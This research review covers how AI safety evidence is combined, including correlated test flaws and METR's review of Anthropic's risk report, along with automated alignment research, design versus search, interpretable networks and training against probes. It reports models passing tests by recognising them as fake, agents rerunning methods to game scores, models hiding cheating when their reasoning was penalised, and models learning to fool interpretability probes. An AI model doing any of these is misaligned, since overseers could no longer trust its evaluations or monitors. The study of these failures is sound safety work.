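A safety assessment also has to combine many results, which Bowkis and colleagues consider another fuzzy task that is hard to supervise. Even if every result is correct within its stated uncertainty, the combined assessment can greatly understate the overall uncertainty when the individual uncertainties are related.

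Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. They run five behavioural tests. A safe model always passes, and a dangerous one passes each test 20% of the time. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model passes all five with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. After five passes, the probability that the model is dangerous is

(0.1 × 0.00032) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.00032),

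or about 1 in 28,000.

Now suppose all five tests take place in the same simulated office, and a dangerous model passes only when it recognises the office as fake. It then recognises either all five tests or none. It still passes each test 20% of the time, but it also passes all five 20% of the time. The probability that the model is dangerous after five passes is now

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2),

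or about 1 in 46. Developers who mistook these for independent tests would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 600. Checking each test separately would not reveal the mistake, because each has the expected accuracy.

| How the tests are related | Chance that a dangerous model passes them all | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 0.032% | 1 in 28,000 |
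| There is a 10% chance that all five share the flaw, and otherwise they are independent | 2.0% | 1 in 445 |
| All five share the flaw | 20% | 1 in 46 |
| All five share the flaw, and the model also passes an independent test of another kind | 4% | 1 in 226 |

Even a small chance that the tests share a flaw accounts for most of the remaining risk. If they do share one, a hundred more tests in the same office would not help. One independent test, perhaps of the model's internal activity, cuts the remaining risk by a factor of about five.

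Pieces of real evidence can share flaws that are harder to notice. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a model is safe, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Agents trained the same way can make the same mistakes, and so can the people who review them. The way flaws in the evidence are related may also change suddenly if a new model gains an ability that many of the papers had assumed it lacked.

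Engineers who write safety cases already use Bayes nets to represent such relationships, but they can include only the ones they know about. Developers could instead rely on a few key papers, but if an agent chose the papers, the developers would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also think existing forms of debate and amplification are poor at combining related probabilities. Prover-estimator debate, which involves estimating how likely subclaims are to be true together, is a partial exception.

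Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates severe misalignment that is pervasive but undetected as "very unlikely". It bases this rating on four claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way the new models were trained, and an alignment assessment. The report rates the individual conclusions only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The overall rating is stronger than any of these, so it depends on how independent the claims are. If similar tests supplied much of the evidence about both the earlier models and the new ones, one fault in those tests would weaken two of the four claims.

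### Agents that improve models on public benchmarks

Some safety work is easier to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train better behaviour into models. They chose ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, made-up claims, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). They judged each method by benchmark results rather than a person's opinion.

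For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, tried them on small open models and shared the results. Each method could train a model for about 30 minutes on one processor. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

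The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across three to five benchmarks. A method that achieved 40%, 40% and 10% would score about 25%, and a method that made no improvement on just one benchmark would score zero. This made it harder to succeed by exploiting a single test. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

Scores rose for all ten failures. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system achieved 23.3% and 29.4% of the possible improvement, so these models still had a long way to go. The researchers then made several checks:

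- The agents never saw one benchmark for each failure. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases.
- The selected methods still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.
- In Petri, an automated audit that invents new scenarios and holds conversations of up to five turns, the selected methods reduced almost every failure at almost every length.

These checks are good evidence that the agents did more than memorise their benchmarks, but they are not fully independent of the original scores. The hidden test for power-seeking used unseen games from a benchmark the agents were already using. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and judged the Petri audits, so a systematic error in that model's judgements could affect every audit.

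After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures they made proposals for. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best from roughly 150 methods, a selection that favours lucky scores. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

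A separate experiment used a much stronger model. Training on only about 2,400 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5 raised the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers rejected any method that made the model recognise tests more often. But because they were optimising the Petri score, it could no longer serve as a separate check.

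The check on general ability was also loose. The researchers rejected a method only if it clearly lowered a model's score on one of three standard tests. On the test of following instructions, the chosen methods lowered scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The test had so few questions that the check could rule out only larger drops.

A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating, and none became a reported result. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same method to try to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

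Chen and colleagues' work is consistent with the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, which they cite as a reason for choosing measurable failures. Agents can improve a score when given a good benchmark, but people still have to decide whether the benchmark represents behaviour in use. Chen and colleagues describe their benchmarks and audits as only proxies for misalignment in deployment. They did not test whether the improvements would last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, and they note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that, for AI companies in general, it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

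### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's August report rates the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company had rated the corresponding risk "very low" in February and raised the rating because of the cybersecurity incidents. One limitation listed in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

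On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also suggested that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

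The basis for METR's agreement will not last if models keep improving. Tests of ability are usually easier to interpret than tests of intentions, although a model might hide what it can do. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic plan, developers don't need to know whether it would try. Once a model can, a low estimate of risk has to rest on the evidence that METR found inadequate.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing. Its feedback led to minor changes in wording and clarity but did not change METR's conclusions.

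Anthropic had already begun to change the terms for later reviews. Five days earlier, it had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It acknowledged that it could not publish all the relevant information and said it wanted outside evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it did.

Greater access helped METR more than it helped the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so METR's judgement mattered most in interpreting it, and outside readers cannot check that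 judgement.

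## Building systems by design instead of search

Before approving a new aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires the manufacturer to describe each subsystem and explain how it works, in addition to conducting test flights. Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) treats such explanations as the normal way to establish trust in a complicated machine, and considers testing from the outside enough only for simple ones.

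Flint proposes that AI developers rely more on design and less on searching for systems that score well. If people understood how a system worked, they would have grounds for judging it even when no score measured what they wanted.

### Two ways to sort a list

Flint imagines a programmer who needs to sort lists of whole numbers but has never seen a sorting algorithm. The programmer could train a neural network. The task suits machine learning unusually well, because the programmer can generate unlimited examples, knows the right answer to each, and knows exactly which inputs are possible.

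Suppose the network passes every test, and a single wrong answer in use would kill many people. Flint would not feel safe using it, because any set of tests has a longest list and a largest number, and the network might fail on longer lists or larger numbers. Tests cannot even cover all the short lists. There are 10²⁰ lists of ten numbers between 0 and 99, and checking them all at a billion tests a second would take more than 3,000 years.

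Random tests support a weaker conclusion. If the network sorts a million random lists without a mistake, its error rate on such lists is probably below three in a million. A system that sorted a billion such lists a day could still get up to 3,000 of them wrong.

The other option is to write an algorithm. Insertion sort, for example, takes the numbers in a list one at a time and puts each in its place among those it has already sorted. Let P(k) be the claim that, after k numbers, the sorted part is in order and contains exactly those k numbers. P(1) is true because a single number is in order. The algorithm puts the next number just before the first larger one, or at the end if there is none, so if P(k) is true, P(k + 1) is also true. The algorithm therefore correctly sorts lists of every length, including lists nobody has tested.

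This proof is short because the program has parts that a person can consider separately. To get similar confidence in the network, Flint would study the operations in each layer, watch numbers pass through, and write rough code describing what larger and larger pieces seemed to do. He does not suggest replacing all machine learning with written algorithms, since machine learning is meant to solve problems for which nobody has an algorithm.

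One commenter thought the example relied too heavily on the demand for perfection. The commenter would choose the network over a person sorting by hand, and would rather build a system that could survive a wrong answer. Flint agreed that the demand was unrealistic, but he thought people would want some guarantees about an advanced AI system to hold at all times, and that testing could not provide them.

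### Construction and factorization

In Flint's account, design alternates between two activities. In *construction*, engineers put materials together until something works. In *factorization*, they reorganise it into parts that each have a *helpful story*, a simple and accurate description. A description is accurate enough if people who rely on it are not harmed or surprised.

A programmer who uses a database thinks of adding a row to a table, without knowing which bits of memory will change. Flint calls a part together with a helpful story like this one an *abstraction layer*. A system is comprehensible if it is an abstraction layer made of comprehensible parts, joined by only a limited amount of construction. Someone can then check any level of the system without understanding all the details at once. A car meets this definition, but a tree still does not after centuries of study.

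Too much construction leads to tangled code that nobody can safely change, while too much factorization at the start fails because engineers divide the system into parts before they understand the problem. Flint took notes every ten minutes during the five hours or so he spent writing a small software tool. When a remote service returned an error, he took it for a permissions problem, but further trials showed that it meant the project did not exist yet. Building the tool had exposed an inaccurate story he was relying on. He also settled details of his goal as he worked, whereas a search needs its objective in advance. These notes cover one programmer's routine job, so they are only weak evidence about design in general.

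Flint describes search as construction without factorization. Most programs that work are tangled, and a performance score does not favour the few that people can follow. Even if training started from a well-organised network, each step would probably make it less organised. A commenter replied that evolution is also a search and produces organisms with distinct parts. Flint agreed, but pointed out that biologists still have to work out what the parts do.

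Adding an explanation afterwards can give a false sense of understanding. Flint discusses medical networks trained so that a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, could approximate their predictions. In one case the tree agreed with the network about 85% to 90% of the time. It was no help in the remaining cases, and it did not describe how the network reached any of its answers.

Flint is more sympathetic to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that developers should train models people can understand directly. When data are limited, many models usually reach almost the same accuracy, and she expects some of them to be simple. Having many candidates is then an advantage, because developers can choose the clearest. Flint would also accept complicated models, provided they came with an accurate manual.

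### Christiano's answer and other objections

In his earlier reply to Christiano, Flint argued that the problem of inaccessible information counts against black-box search in general. Christiano had described the alternative as hoping to find some other way to produce powerful AI. Flint found this description strange, since people design nearly everything they use, from toothbrushes to aeroplanes.

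Christiano agreed that this record was a reason for hope, but said that in AI, design was being "badly outperformed by search" and there were no competitive designs to imitate. His main reason for optimism was that AI systems might do the designing, so that design, like search, could benefit from more computing power. He did not know whether this would be enough. He preferred to prepare for a future in which developers kept using dangerous kinds of search, and said he would turn to design if making search safe began to look hopeless.

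Another commenter summed up the history of AI as very clever people trying for a long time to build systems without search, and doing badly until they began searching on a very large scale. Flint mostly agreed, but noted that self-driving cars still relied heavily on designed algorithms.

A third commenter suggested that the advantage of search depends on where developers use it. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, combines a trained network with hand-designed rules for looking ahead. Its successor MuZero also learns a model of the game, and performs only somewhat better. If search has only a small advantage at the level of overall structure, developers could design that structure and search for the rest. Another commenter objected that people also design the algorithms that train neural networks, so by this standard almost every AI system would be a mixture of design and search.

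It seems harder to answer the objection that a designed system can still learn things its makers may be unable to read. Even if engineers understand every part of a learning system, once it reads a book it contains knowledge that nobody put there. One researcher who studied hand-written learning algorithms reported that inaccessible information remained a very hard problem with those algorithms too. Flint replied that design should at least shape the basic architecture, which would then use search to explain its observations and make plans. This would help people understand how the system learns, but they would still need a way to find out what it had learned.

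A developer might try to solve this by searching for a model and its explanation together. Christiano doubted that this would count as design, because the search would have selected the model for its score rather than for the truth of its explanation. Flint agreed that such a search could not work. Nobody can score whether an explanation is faithful, for the same reason that the astronomers in his example could not score a description of planetary motion. He thought people would have to build the system and its explanation together, piece by piece.

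### Networks trained to be readable

Since 2020, researchers have tried to make networks easier to factorize by changing the training process. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 stayed nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

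For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the network as they could without pushing its error above a fixed level. The remaining part, called a circuit, had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the corresponding circuit in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

One circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. Roughly, it detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but only 0.01 over 200, so the researchers predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability had the same weakness. The researchers had used the explanation to find a fault on inputs outside the original tests, which is what Flint wanted explanations for.

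Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of comparable ability, both to train and to use. Gao and colleagues found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and think the method is unlikely ever to produce a leading model. They chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial share of the remaining weights could be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models it examined.

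Developers can use much larger models if they are content to understand less. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and a layer of named concepts just before its output. An automated system labelled the training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as sports or state elections. The model's score for each possible next token is then an exact sum:

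score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

The model learns the unnamed concepts on its own during training. A user can see how much each concept contributed to a word and strengthen or suppress a concept without retraining the model.

Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. In smaller experiments, the penalty for adding the concept layer did not grow with scale. But Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model. An ordinary trained network still does the calculations that activate each concept. A concept named "sports" might also carry information about gender, which would make the name misleading even though the sum was exact.

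### AI systems as designers

Some small-scale evidence now supports Christiano's hope that AI systems might do the designing. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026), language models such as Claude Opus 5.5 built transformers for 17 tasks, 13 algorithmic and four involving language. Across three language models, 76 of 78 runs on the algorithmic tasks produced a transformer with a perfect score on hidden tests. Results on the language tasks were less complete. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, accuracy on hidden tests ranged from 71.1% to 87.3%.

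The researchers also tested whether the transformers had short, accurate explanations. They took the best transformer that Opus 5.5 had built for each task, described it in at most 200 words, and had it rebuilt twice from the description alone. All the rebuilt algorithmic transformers were perfect on the hidden tests and had, on average, 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals. Control models were just as accurate but had 2,043 times as many. The descriptions therefore seem to have conveyed how the originals worked, not only what they did.

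This is a useful test of whether a story is helpful, because a vague or false story would not help anyone rebuild the same compact system. However, the tasks were very small, and the AI systems could check their work against visible tests, so some trial and error remained.

AI-designed systems could become harder to understand as they become less familiar. One of Flint's readers observed that Isaac Newton could not have figured out how a smartphone works, even though people designed it. Flint replied that whether people can understand a device also depends on its documentation. Newton would have needed a very long manual, and people may need one too if AI systems invent their own concepts.

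When software has an exact specification, an AI system can write a program along with a machine-checked proof that the program meets the specification. Even blind search could then produce a sorting program that works on every list, whether or not anyone can follow its code. This approach does not extend to recognizing cats and dogs, which machine learning does well, or to answering questions honestly, because nobody can write an exact specification of a dog or an honest answer.

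### Using interpretability to guide training

Some developers want to keep search but watch more closely what it changes. Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. Its essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes breaking each training update into labelled parts and choosing which to keep. For example, a model that trains on maths solutions written in pirate slang learns both the maths and the slang, but a developer might want only the maths.

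Deleting the part of the update associated with slang does not work, because the model learns another way to represent slang. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that do not work against what the training data reward. The company does not plan to write networks by hand, so its approach is a more closely supervised search rather than design in Flint's sense.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used this approach to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. They worked with Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters:

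1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, checked claims in Gemma's answers.
2. The researchers trained probes on Gemma's internal activity to reproduce these verdicts.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning used these scores as part of the reward.

The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims unaided. Another 13 came from fixing or retracting claims, and 35 from leaving those corrections in the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Using the same monitoring and in-text corrections with the original model, without this training, reduced hallucinations by about 31%.

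The trained model made as many claims as before, so it had not simply become vaguer. Its scores on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a drop from 69.2% to 67.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Computing the probe rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check every answer.

### When interpretability becomes the score

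A probe can distinguish two models that give the same answers but work differently inside. But if the probe supplies the score, training may favour a model whose unwanted behaviour the probe doesn't detect. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this objection in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Similarly, when OpenAI researchers penalised models' written reasoning, the models learned to hide their cheating.

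A model trained against a probe of its internal activity may learn the behaviour that developers want, or it may learn to fool the probe. Which it learns depends partly on which is easier, because training usually takes the easiest route to a higher score. An imperfect probe can therefore still work, as long as fooling it is harder than learning the intended behaviour. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda points out that all training optimises some proxy, and he sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on behaviour but forbid those based on internal activity.

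Prasad and colleagues made the reward probes harder to fool by running them on a frozen copy of the original model. Training could change what the new model wrote, but not how the frozen copy represented that text. To earn an undeserved reward, the new model would have had to produce wording that misled the copy. It apparently did not do so in 360 training steps, and the probes still worked when run on the trained model. The researchers acknowledge that this could change with more training.

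Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) gives a more general version of this idea. The obvious danger arises when the reward directly changes the part of the system that the interpretability tool reads. Byrnes thinks the human brain avoids this by updating beliefs and desires separately. People can feel rewarded by believing that a distant friend is happy, but the reward does not directly change the belief. Even with separate updates, if a system happened upon a deception that the tool missed, the reward would make it more likely to repeat that deception.

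The training method also matters. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) found that a probe for toxic language remained useful after a model was trained on comparisons between answers, but training directly on selected example answers did not have this advantage.

Measures of readability can diverge from how well people understand a model, even without any deception by the model. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling's four interpretability measures improve with scale, but three of them closely match quantities that training directly optimises. One of these three is the share of each prediction that passes through the concept layer, which includes both named and unnamed concepts. If named concepts contribute 1 unit, unnamed concepts 8 and everything outside the layer 1, the share is 90%, although named concepts account for only 10% of the prediction. The fourth measure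 uses a language model to judge whether the words each concept promotes match the concept's name. It is better evidence because no training objective targets it directly.

One precaution is to keep some interpretability techniques out of training. Goodfire suggests training with one set and testing with another. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) similarly argues that the main danger is training on every reliable method, which leaves none for checking the result. Nanda is particularly wary of repeatedly retraining a probe during training, because the model may develop internal activity that no probe can read. He also notes that nobody yet has a lie detector he would trust for the final check.

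The check has to be independent of the reward in other ways too. Prasad and colleagues used Gemini both to label the data for their reward probes and to count the hallucinations that remained. They audited many of its verdicts by hand, but any mistake that Gemini made consistently and the audit missed would have affected the reward and been left out of the final count.
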